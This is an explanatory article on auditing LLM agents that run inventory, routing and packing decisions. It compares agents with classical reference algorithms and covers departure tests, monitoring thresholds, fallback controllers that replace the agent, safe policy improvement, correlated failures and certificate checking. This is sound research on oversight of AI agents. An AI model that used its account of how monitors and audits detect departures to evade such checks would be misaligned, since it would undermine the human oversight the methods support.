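# Classical optimizers as reference policies for auditing the decisions of language model agents

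## Comparing an agent's decisions with an algorithm's

A large language model (LLM) agent observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out, often through software tools such as an ordering form or a database. Companies now use such agents to decide how much stock to order, which job to run next and where to send a truck. Researchers have studied these decisions since the Second World War in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations and systems, and textbooks contain algorithms for many of them. An auditor can run the relevant algorithm on the situation the agent faced and compare its answer with the agent's.

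A café makes a good first case. Andon Labs lets AI agents run real businesses, including shops and cafés. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive while sub-agents handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes a tiny Stockholm café whose agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Some days the agent orders far too much bread, and on others it misses the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas have to take sandwiches off the menu. The shop in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) also belongs to Andon Labs.

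An auditor can see without an algorithm that an order for 6,000 napkins is too large, but a mistake in a bread order is harder to spot. Suppose a café's agent orders 150 rolls for tomorrow. Each roll that sells earns a margin of 4, each roll left over at closing costs 1, and customers usually want about 100, give or take 20. The agent gives reasons for its order, but an auditor who has never run a café cannot tell whether they are sound, or even whether they describe how the agent arrived at 150. The auditor can, however, put the same figures into a standard formula, which gives 117.

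### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way for restocking, where a policy takes the history observed so far and returns production and shipment decisions. The rule can work in any way internally, so a formula is a policy, and so is an LLM with its prompt and tools, although the LLM may return different orders when run twice on the same inputs.

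An audit compares the agent's decisions with those of a reference policy, which here is usually a classical algorithm. A departure is a decision by the agent that differs from the reference policy's decision in the same situation. If the agent saw the algorithm's recommendation before deciding, the departure is also an override.

People who train language models use "reference policy" for something else. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in related methods, the reference policy is an earlier version of the model itself. Training rewards the new model for good answers and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the old one:

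objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the two models' distributions over the text they produce, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier model is the reference because training starts from it, whether or not it is good at ordering bread.

Algorithms differ in whether they guarantee the best answer. A solver is software that searches for the best solution to a formally stated problem. An exact solver, given enough time, finds that solution and proves that no other is better. A heuristic is a simpler rule that usually decides well but has no such guarantee. Both can serve as references within one family of problems. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested language models on 19 inventory problems in which deliveries take a fixed time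 and customers leave if the shelf is empty. The benchmark was the exact optimum for the six problems with the shortest delivery times, where it could be computed, and the best available heuristic for the other 13.

The optimality gap expresses how much worse a decision is than the best possible one. If C(x) is the expected cost of decision x, then

gap(x) = 100% × [C(x) − C(best)] / C(best)

Regret compares whole policies, and the comparator need not be the best one. If V is the total value a policy can expect to earn, the regret of following the agent's policy π instead of a better policy π₀ is

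regret(π) = V(π₀) − V(π)

Both formulas depend on whether the agent is compared with a proven optimum or a heuristic. The gap to a proven optimum cannot be negative, but the gap to a heuristic can be, because an agent may outperform it. In Baek's tests, the strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, matched the exact optimum where one existed. On two problems of supplying several stores through a warehouse, it found policies that cost about 23% less on average than the tuned textbook rule. An auditor who treated that rule as the right answer would have recorded these savings as a large error.

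Some published scores can be mistaken for optimality gaps. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's profit by the revenue it would have earned by meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock. Hardly any policy comes close to that figure when demand is uncertain, so a score of 0.5 does not mean the agent earned 50% less than the best possible policy would have.

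### What qualifies an algorithm as a reference

Even if a language model can beat the textbook rule, the rule is still useful for checking the model's decisions because people understand it. The obvious alternative is to check them with a second language model, which Dai and colleagues consider a weak safeguard because it often shares the first one's data and blind spots.

The restocking rule that Baek and colleagues ran alongside their agents is well suited to auditing. Its stated objective is the margin on units sold minus a charge for each unit held over. It explicitly assumes that demand in each period is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution and that orders arrive after the delay the supplier promised. The same inputs always produce the same order, so the researchers ran the rule once on each problem in their classroom experiment and the LLM pipeline 100 times. The rule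 takes very little computation because it needs only a mean, a standard deviation and one value from a statistical table.

The rule's failures are also predictable. It cannot detect that an order went missing, or that demand doubled last week, because it weights old and new sales equally. This predictability may be the rule's most useful property for an audit, because when the agent departs from the rule, the auditor has only a few things to check: whether a delivery failed to arrive, whether recent sales differ from older ones, and whether the supplier has been running late.

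The algorithm doesn't have to be old or written by a person. In one of Baek's set-ups, the model sees a description of a class of problems, but not the individual problems, and writes a single program that must solve each one within 30 seconds. The program takes little compute to run, and its code is readable, so people can inspect it. But Baek acknowledges that nobody knows how these programs behave outside the families tested. When the class was too broad, covering all queueing networks of a certain type, the single program did much worse than programs written for each kind of network. People have also had decades to learn where the textbook rules fail, and it will take time to learn the same about these programs.

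### Four uses

The least intrusive way to use an optimizer is to score the agent's decisions afterwards. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave language models a one-period ordering problem and compared their average orders with the optimum. In one version with a high margin, the best order was 225 and GPT-4 averaged 182. With a low margin, the best order fell to 75, but GPT-4 still averaged 175. Neither average looks absurd by itself, but comparison with the optimum shows that GPT-4 reduced its order by 7 when it should have reduced it by 150. The models are long out of date, but the method is instructive. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of LLMs as inventory managers, agents play 20 rounds of the same kind of problem so that researchers can look for anchoring, the habit of starting from a handy number such as average demand or the last round's sales.

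A comparison can also run while the agent works, with a person called in when the two orders differ too much. Banks have long done something similar with their financial models. In guidance from 2011, a copy of which is held by the federal deposit insurer (FDIC, 2024), US regulators asked banks to investigate the source and size of any discrepancy between a model and a benchmark. A discrepancy was not necessarily an error, since the benchmark is itself only "an alternative prediction". Close agreement counted in the model's favour, though banks were not to draw "a false degree of comfort" from it. According to the guidance, a model probably needs rebuilding if people often overrule it or if their overrides keep improving the results.

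In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced its 2011 guidance. The new text, titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still mentions benchmarking against other models, but only in one clause. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope and leaves each bank to decide how to control them. The 2011 reasoning about discrepancies between a model and its benchmark still fits an LLM agent, but supervisors do not apply it to one in the new text.

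Whoever sets the alarm has to choose how large a difference triggers it. A threshold of 5 rolls would send the bread order to the reviewer every morning, while a threshold of 200 would flag only the napkins. Dai and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off among missed problems, false alarms, delay and the reviewers' workload, and want it made explicitly.

In the third use, the agent sees the algorithm's recommendation before it decides. Baek and colleagues put the rule's recommended order into the prompt, together with its formula and known limitations, and instructed the model to override it if it saw a lost shipment, a seasonal product or a shift in demand. An agent that orders 117 after reading "117" may have checked the figure or merely copied it, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from an agent that had never seen the number. An override, however, comes with a claim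 that the auditor can check, such as that the shipment due on Tuesday never came. Baek and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which the model forecasts demand and the rule computes the order. The auditor then has to check the forecast, because the arithmetic can no longer be wrong.

Finally, the algorithm can take over from the agent. Dai and colleagues sketch this for a factory supplying a distribution centre. Software monitors for declining service, sudden jumps in delivery times, and orders that vary more than the demand behind them. If any of these crosses its limit, a conservative restocking rule replaces the agent. If the trouble persists, a person must authorise each commitment. The scheme is a design without an experiment, although engineers have long built physical systems in which a simple controller can take over.

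An algorithm that suits one of these uses may not suit another. An algorithm used to score an agent's decisions should be close to optimal, but it can be slow. The 2011 bank guidance, for example, allowed for checking pricing models against more accurate ones that take too long to run every day. A fallback has to produce a decision immediately. It should also be a trusted policy, meaning one that people know behaves acceptably, even if it doesn't earn the most profit possible.

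### The newsvendor rule

The formula that gave 117 rolls solves the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The reasoning behind the formula proceeds one unit at a time.

Consider the last roll in an order of Q. If enough customers come, it sells and earns 4. If not, it goes in the bin and costs 1. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand is Q or less. Ignoring the small difference that whole rolls make, the last roll has an expected gain of 4 × (1 − F(Q)) and an expected loss of 1 × F(Q). The first rolls of the day are almost certain to sell, so the gain is far larger than the loss. Every further roll is a little less likely to sell than the one before it. The café should keep adding rolls until gain and loss are equal:

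4 × (1 − F(Q)) = 1 × F(Q)

F(Q) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

This 0.8 is the critical fractile, the probability of meeting all demand that best balances the cost of too little stock against the cost of too much. It equals the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit left over. With these prices, the café should have enough rolls on 80% of days and run out on the other 20%, because being one roll short costs four times as much as having one left over.

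Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Teaching slides from Seoul National University use costs of 80 and 20 and get the same 0.8. When the margin is thin, the rule sets an order below average demand. In an example from Georgia Tech, a unit earns $0.30 if it sells and loses $0.50 if it doesn't, and demand is between 35 and 40. The 37th unit is expected to make a net profit of 10 cents and the 38th a net loss of 10 cents, so the seller stops at 37, just under the average of 37.5.

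To turn 0.8 into a number of rolls, the auditor needs the distribution of demand. Suppose demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. In any normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies below a point about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the order is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 rolls.

A base-stock policy applies the same idea to goods that can be stored from one period to the next. It sets a target for stock on hand plus stock on order, and each period's order raises that total to the target. The target equals expected demand until the next order can arrive, plus a safety margin that grows with the critical fractile and the uncertainty of demand.

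The formula for the rolls uses only two costs and the mean, standard deviation and shape of the demand distribution. The agent had those figures too, and may also have had the weather forecast, a message from a regular customer, or an inaccurate memory of last week's order. Was the agent wrong to order 150 rolls?

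## What a departure from the algorithm can mean

Ordering 150 rolls was a mistake if the café can expect about 100 customers tomorrow, but a good decision if it can expect 140. An auditor can work out the cost in each case from the figures already given: a missed sale costs 4, a leftover roll costs 1, and demand has a standard deviation of 20.

### When 150 rolls is the better order

An, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions*, write a seller's cost for one period as

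cost = b × (demand − order)⁺ + h × (order − demand)⁺

Here b is the cost of being one unit short, h is the cost of having one left over, and the raised plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. For normally distributed demand with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an order of Q leaves on average

leftovers = σ × [z × Φ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (Q − μ) / σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. Average missed sales equal average leftovers minus (Q − μ), because leftovers minus missed sales always equals the order minus demand.

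If mean demand is 100, the formula's order (116.8 before rounding) leaves 19.1 rolls unsold on average and misses 2.2 sales, which costs about 28. An order of 150 leaves 50 rolls unsold and misses almost no sales, so it costs about 50.

Now suppose the agent read an email about a lunch promotion that starts tomorrow and lifts mean demand to 140. The formula's order leaves 1.2 rolls unsold and misses 24.4 sales, at a cost of about 99. The agent's order leaves 14 rolls and misses 4 sales, at a cost of about 30.

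| Expected cost | Order 117 | Order 150 |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion (mean demand 100) | 28 | 50 |
| Promotion (mean demand 140) | 99 | 30 |

The agent's order therefore saves 69 if the promotion happens and wastes 22 if it doesn't. With p as the chance of the promotion, the departure pays when

p × 69 > (1 − p) × 22

p > 22 / (69 + 22) ≈ 0.24

An agent could be wrong about promotions three times out of four and still roughly break even, because running out of rolls costs much more than throwing some away.

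The café could also order a number other than 117 or 150. If the chance of a promotion is 24%, ordering about 132 rolls would cost 39 on average, compared with 45 for either 117 or 150. Ordering 150 is best only when the chance is about 64%. If the email only raised the idea of a promotion, 150 may be a better order than 117 but still too many.

The order alone doesn't show which row of the table applies, so the auditor has to check whether the claimed email exists, whether it is about tomorrow, and whether earlier promotions raised demand by anything like 40. The day's sales would not settle the matter, because a day with 130 customers is only about 2.7 times as likely with the promotion as without it.

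### Five causes of a departure

The promotion may explain the 33 extra rolls. The agent may also have miscalculated, found a better solution to the same problem, pursued a different objective, or produced 150 by chance.

Chance is the easiest cause to check. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same inputs can produce different orders. The auditor can restore the agent's starting state and run it twenty more times with those inputs. If the orders average 118 and range from 90 to 150, the original order was due to chance, but if they cluster around 150, the cause is systematic.

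The auditor can then score both decisions using the algorithm's own objective and demand model. If the agent's decision scores better, the agent has searched better than the algorithm. This can happen when the reference is a heuristic, as with the warehouse policies in Baek's tests, but not with the rolls, where the formula gives the exact optimum. The scoring should use simulated demand that the agent did not see during its search. Some solutions come with a certificate, which lets a simple program check them without repeating the search.

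If the agent's decision scores worse than the algorithm's under the algorithm's own assumptions, the agent may have used information the algorithm lacked. To check, the auditor can delete the email about the promotion and run the agent again. If the order drops to about 117, the email caused the departure. If the agent still orders 150, it used the email only as a justification. The auditor can also give the information to the algorithm. With a mean of 140, the formula gives an order of 157, only 7 more than the agent's. Neither test can show that the promotion is real, so the auditor has to ask whoever runs it.

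A different objective and a miscalculation are harder to tell apart. The agent may have been instructed never to disappoint a customer. If it therefore treats a missed sale as 160 times as costly as a leftover roll, an order of 150 is optimal, and it would over-order every product. But an agent that always adds 2.5 standard deviations, where the formula adds 0.84, would place the same orders. The auditor can distinguish the two by raising the cost of a leftover roll from 1 to 4. An agent that values a missed sale at 160 should then cut its order to about 139, while one that always adds 2.5 standard deviations would still order 150. The auditor can also have the agent compute the order with code, which should fix an arithmetic error but leave the agent's priorities unchanged.

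A departure can have several causes at once. For example, an agent that orders 200 rolls on the day of a real promotion has good information but still orders 43 too many.

### The best-looking alternative

If an agent considers thirty alternatives to the algorithm's decision and picks the one with the highest estimated profit, that option will probably earn less than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this tends to happen even when every estimate is unbiased. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose profit was overestimated.

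Suppose three alternatives are exactly as good as the reference, and each estimate of their advantage has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty such alternatives it averages about 2, so an agent that chooses the alternative with the highest estimate expects a substantial gain and gets none. This disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler kept when they corrected their simulated figures the following year.

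*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when companies run randomised trials of product changes, the trials they select for launch often overstate the effect of the change. An auditor who collects only an agent's most impressive departures will overstate the agent's skill in the same way.

The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards what departures usually achieve:

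adjusted gain = w × estimated gain + (1 − w) × usual gain

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true gains across departures and s is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Suppose departures usually gain nothing, with τ = 2 and s = 4. Then w is 0.2, and an estimated gain of 10 shrinks to 2. The auditor needs a record of past departures to set these numbers. An auditor without one can instead remove the bias by testing the chosen option on fresh data.

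### Guarantees for leaving a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring. Researchers in the field have worked out when records from an old policy justify switching to a new one.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh present an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance and an error probability δ. It returns a policy that performs below the minimum with probability at most δ. If the user sets the minimum to the reference policy's performance, the returned policy is worse than the reference with probability at most δ.

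The guarantee rests on importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's value by reweighting the old policy's records:

estimated value = average of [π_new(action | situation) / π_ref(action | situation)] × reward

If the reference ordered 150 on 2% of comparable days and the agent would do so on 40%, each recorded day with an order of 150 counts twenty times, the ratio of the two rates, so a few unusual days can dominate the estimate. When decisions come in sequences, these ratios multiply. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a result that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

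A textbook rule works poorly as a reference for this method. The newsvendor formula gives an order of 117 every time, so the records contain no days with an order of 150, and the ratio would divide by zero. The café can partly avoid the problem by replaying past demand with a different order, since customers don't react to how many rolls the baker delivered. But on the days that matter most for judging an order of 150, when the café ran out, the till recorded 117 sales and nothing about the customers who left without rolls.

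Repeated changes also weaken the guarantee. The original paper put the chance of accepting a bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5% and a new policy every month, the bound after a year is 60%. An LLM agent's policy changes whenever the provider updates the model or somebody edits the prompt, and the people running the agent may not notice every change.

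#### Copying the reference where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues take a different approach, known as SPIBB. It starts from a fixed set of records and a known baseline policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy satisfies

value(new policy) ≥ value(baseline) − ζ

where ζ is a tolerated loss. The method counts how often each action occurs in each situation in the records. Below a threshold count, the new policy takes the action exactly as often as the baseline does. Elsewhere it can choose whatever looks best.

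Suppose a café's previous manager ordered 110 rolls on 45% of days, 120 on 50% and 150 on 5%, and only 110 and 120 pass the threshold. SPIBB keeps 150 at 5% and moves the other 95% to whichever of 110 and 120 earned more. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can reduce the use of a rarely tested action but never increase it. This variant loses the formal guarantee but was even safer than the original in their simulations.

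The theory requires a lot of data. Laroche and colleagues start from an existing bound on how many observations of each combination of situation and order are enough to trust the records completely. For a one-period problem with two situations, ten possible orders, a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum reward, and δ at 5%, the bound requires about 6,500 observations of each of the twenty combinations, or nearly 18 years of daily orders for each. SPIBB lets the user set a lower threshold, but this loosens the guarantee.

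The guarantee also assumes a finite list of situations and an environment that stays the same. An LLM agent's situation includes the emails, notes and earlier conversation in its prompt, and hardly any combination of these occurs twice, so SPIBB applied literally would copy the baseline almost every time. An auditor could group situations into a few types, such as weekdays with and without a promotion, but the guarantee would then hold only if the omitted details didn't matter.

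#### Limiting the size of a departure

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how much more often than the reference the new policy may take any action. The permitted policy is proportional to

min(π_new, β × π_ref)

Suppose the reference orders 150 on 1% of days and the agent would do so on 30%. If β is 5, the method cuts the 30% to 5%, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. To choose β, it starts with a small value and raises it gradually, estimating the risk from past records at each step, and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit α. The average loss is then at most α plus a term that is small if replacing one record would barely change the chosen β.

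The procedure deals with a version of the optimizer's curse. Someone who tries several policies and deploys the boldest one that looks safe tends to pick a policy that is riskier than it looks in the records. Prinster and colleagues' guarantee accounts for this selection. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecule-design problem. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals eventually violated the constraints. With a moderate limit, the model wasted fewer trials and found slightly better sequences.

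The guarantee requires knowing the probability of each action, which is hard for an LLM agent. Many different chains of text can end in an order for 150 rolls, so the auditor would have to estimate the probability from repeated runs. The situations the agent faces must also keep coming from the same distribution. Even then, the guarantee covers the average over many decisions, so it cannot show that tomorrow's order is safe. A deterministic reference is again a problem because it gives an order of 150 zero probability, and β times zero is zero, so the agent could never order 150. To learn what happens, the café would have to order 150 on a few randomly chosen days, at an expected cost of about 22 each.

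Information missing from the records can bias any of these estimates. Suppose past orders of 150 all came on promotion days, but nobody saved the emails. The records would make 150 look profitable on ordinary days too. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) computes how a new policy compares with a baseline in the worst case. If the new policy is still better in that case, the improvement is guaranteed under the method's assumptions. A café can more easily save everything the agent reads.

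### Using a forecast of unknown quality

Another body of theory fits LLM agents better because it makes no assumptions about how a prediction is made. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) describes algorithms that take advice from any kind of predictor. Their consistency is how close the result comes to the best possible one as the prediction error goes to zero. Their robustness is a limit on how bad the result can be when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong.

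The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs 10, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst, the skier pays 19 when buying at once would have cost 10, a ratio of 1.9.

A skier with a forecast could buy on day 5 if it predicts a season of at least ten days, and otherwise wait until day 20. If the forecast is right, the skier pays at most 1.4 times the minimum. If it predicts a short season and the snow lasts, the skier pays 29 instead of 10, a ratio of 2.9. Trusting the forecast more lowers the first ratio and raises the second.

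Better algorithms cannot remove this trade-off. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies forecasts that give a probability for each season length. Let b be the price of the skis. Any algorithm whose extra cost is at most of order √b when the forecast is correct must risk an extra cost of order b log b when the forecast is wrong. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) considers a person who must accept or reject offers as they arrive. When the predictions of each offer's value can be wrong in any way, consistency and robustness, as shares of the best achievable value, cannot add up to more than 1. For example, an algorithm that guarantees 90% of that value with perfect predictions can guarantee at most 10% with bad ones.

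An and colleagues apply the idea to a newsvendor who orders repeatedly while average demand drifts. Their policy relies on forecasts when they are accurate and on recent sales otherwise, and it doesn't require knowing the forecasts' accuracy in advance. They tested it on data, some of it from a chain of drug stores. The table gives the costs at two of the stores.

| | Recent sales only | Forecasts only | Combined policy |
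|---|---|---|---|
| Store with good forecasts | $28,303 | $14,454 | $14,454 |
| Store with poor forecasts | $23,460 | $35,600 | $23,899 |

The same forecasting method produced both sets of forecasts, but its success at one store didn't show how well it would do at the other. An auditor shouldn't assume that an agent that forecasts bread well also forecasts soup well.

The combined policy has to know roughly how much average demand can vary. An and colleagues measure this with a number v between 0 and 1, where 1 means that demand can change almost arbitrarily. A second number, a, describes the forecast error: over T periods the errors add up to T^a. If v is known, the policy's regret grows roughly as

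T^min{(3 + v)/4, a}

The best policy without forecasts has the first exponent and a policy that always follows forecasts has the second, so the combined policy does about as well as the better of the two. But An and colleagues prove that if both v and a are unknown, no policy can guarantee better than the larger exponent. A better guarantee requires outside knowledge, such as a history of how demand changes or confirmation that the promotion is real.

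These guarantees apply to an algorithm that receives a forecast and makes the decision itself. An LLM can supply the forecast, as it did in one version of Baek and colleagues' experiment. An agent that can order any amount does not have these guarantees, however good its forecasts are.

### When the reference is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the algorithm correctly solved the problem it was given, but its code may contain a mistake. Software testers have long had to check programs without knowing the right answers. They sometimes write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs. They call the second program a pseudo-oracle because it stands in for an oracle, a source of correct outputs. A reference algorithm serves as a pseudo-oracle for an agent. The two can agree and both be wrong. If they disagree on the same fully specified problem, either at least one is wrong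 or the problem has several equally good answers.

Engineers have relied on such comparisons in physical systems. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two separately written programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected. The comparison catches a fault in one program but misses a fault that makes both produce the same wrong output.

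#### Changing one input

A metamorphic test doesn't need a second program. The tester changes one input and checks that the output moves as theory requires. For the newsvendor problem, with normally distributed demand, theory gives several such requirements:

- If mean demand rises by 40 and nothing else changes, the order should rise by 40.
- If both costs double, the order should stay the same.
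- If the cost of a leftover rises from 1 to 4, the order should fall from 117 to 100.
- If the product's name changes but its demand and costs do not, the order should stay the same.

These tests work on the reference as well as the agent. GPT-4 would have failed the cost test in the newsvendor experiment described earlier, where it hardly changed its order when the margin fell. With an LLM, the tester should compare averages over several runs, because a random change between single runs can look like a violation.

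Passing one test proves little. An agent that always adds 2.5 standard deviations to mean demand would pass the tests in which mean demand changes, all costs double or the product's name changes, and would fail only when the cost of leftover stock changes. The tester therefore needs requirements that cover every input the decision should depend on.

#### Programs that fail together

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

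Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases with two or more failures.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the comparison. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. The experiment covered one small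 program, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other programs.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 language models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the initial 200 cases. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of the million new cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. These circles often differ, and the mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in different programming languages.

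Ron and colleagues nevertheless found that majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes made by only one of the three programs, but not those shared by two.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models, most of them small or old by now. Majority voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% as much when one model had written all the programs. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more often on edge cases, such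 as the largest input the specification allows.

Shared errors matter when a language model writes the reference algorithm, as in Baek's experiments. Suppose the reference and the agent are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If half of the agent's errors fell in the same cases as the reference's, both would be wrong in 2.5%, ten times as many. For example, both might subtract the rolls already on order from the target twice, and so order too few. The café would then keep running out of rolls, but the audit would show no departure.

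Using a different model to write the reference should help somewhat, but the auditor cannot assume that the two models fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. An auditor can instead look for shared mistakes with metamorphic tests and small cases solved by hand. For a restocking program, the cases should include a day with no demand, a delivery that never arrives and an order already on its way.

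## Checking decisions with validators, bounds and proofs

For many packing, routing and planning problems, an auditor can check an agent's decision against the problem itself instead of comparing it with another program's answer. Checking a decision can be far easier than finding a good one. For example, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose a van's load from 50 parcels. A good algorithm skips most of them but still has to search. To check whether a proposed load fits, an auditor only has to add up the parcels' weights.

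The total weight shows that the load is valid, meaning that it obeys the rules of the problem. Showing that the load earns within 5% of the best possible amount, or that no other load earns more, takes more evidence because it requires a comparison with every load the agent didn't choose.

### A van and three parcels

Suppose a van can carry 10 units of weight and each parcel earns a fee on delivery.

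| Parcel | Fee | Weight | Fee per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 8 |

This is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to maximize the total value of the items packed without exceeding a capacity. The reference is a greedy heuristic that loads parcels in descending order of fee per unit of weight and skips any that don't fit. It loads A, has 4 units of capacity left, and stops with 60 in fees. The agent loads B and C and earns 85.

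The agent's load weighs exactly 10, so it is valid, and it earns 25 more than the reference's. The auditor still doesn't know whether some other load would earn 120. To find out, suppose the van's owner charged rent of 9 for each unit of weight. Parcel A would pay 54 in rent and earn 60, a surplus of 6. B would break even and C would lose 5, so no load can have a surplus above 6. The rent for a full van is 90. Since the fees equal the rent plus the surplus,

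fees ≤ 9 × 10 + 6 = 96

The agent's 85 is 11 below this ceiling, so it falls short of the best load by at most 11/96, or 11.5%.

The rent of 9 is a certificate, and the auditor doesn't have to know who proposed it or how, because any rent of zero or more gives a true ceiling. A rent of 8 gives a ceiling of 97, a rent of 10 gives 100, and a rent of zero gives 145, the sum of all the fees. An agent that proposes a bad rent can only make its own load look worse than it is.

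The 11.5% is an upper limit on the agent's error, and the actual error is zero. If the van carries A, neither of the other parcels fits, so the load earns 60. If it doesn't carry A, it can earn at most 85, by carrying B and C. These two cases cover every possible load, so no load earns more than the agent's.

Solvers for such problems often split the problem into cases, compute a ceiling for each, and discard any case whose ceiling is no higher than the best solution found so far. A solver that runs out of time reports the remaining difference between its ceiling and the value of its best solution as the gap. Many solvers divide this difference by the value of the solution, which would give 12.9% for the van. An auditor shouldn't record the gap as the agent's error, because part or all of it may come from a loose ceiling.

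### Where the price comes from

The rent of 9 comes from linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear limits. If the van could carry fractions of parcels, its problem would have the standard form

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

where x lists the fraction of each parcel in the van, c lists the fees, and A and b describe the limits. Every such problem has a dual, which looks for a price y for each limit:

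minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0

In the van's case, the prices are 9 for a unit of capacity, 6 for the rule that the van can take parcel A only once, and zero for the same rule on B and C. For any x and y that satisfy their constraints,

c·x ≤ y·Ax ≤ y·b

The first inequality holds because the prices cover every parcel's fee, and the second because the load stays within the limits. If the two ends are equal, both are optimal. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recommends checking linear programs this way. A van that could carry all of A and four-fifths of B would earn 96, so no set of prices can lower the ceiling below that. The remaining gap of 11 arises because parcels can't be split.

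The same thing happens with delivery routes. In a small example from McConnell and colleagues, the cheapest round trip costs 10, but the linear program gives a lower bound of only 9. An agent that found the best route would still appear to have a 10% gap.

Solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers, so their prices may be slightly wrong. The auditor can keep the approximate price and recalculate everything that depends on it. With a rent of 8.99, the surpluses become 6.06 for A and 0.05 for B, and the ceiling rises to 96.01, which is a little higher than necessary but still proven.

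### Algorithms that prove their answers

McConnell and colleagues want programs to routinely supply this kind of evidence. They call an algorithm certifying if it returns a witness, or certificate, along with each answer, so that a separate, much simpler checker can confirm the answer for that input.

Suppose a manager wants to divide the staff into two shifts so that nobody works with a person they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the two lists of names are the certificate, and the checker confirms that no quarrel is between two people on the same list. If it is impossible, the algorithm returns a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. People around the ring would have to alternate between shifts, but because their number is odd, the last person would end up on the same shift as the first. The checker confirms that the number is odd and that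 the quarrels are real. The manager doesn't need to know the harder theorem that every impossible case contains such a ring.

In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn calls this "trustless computing" and notes that a developer could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. That suits LLM agents, whose providers often keep the models private. The agent can write the certificate or get it from a solver, and the auditor can use the same checker either way. If the checker rejects the certificate, the agent hasn't proved its answer, though the answer might still be right.

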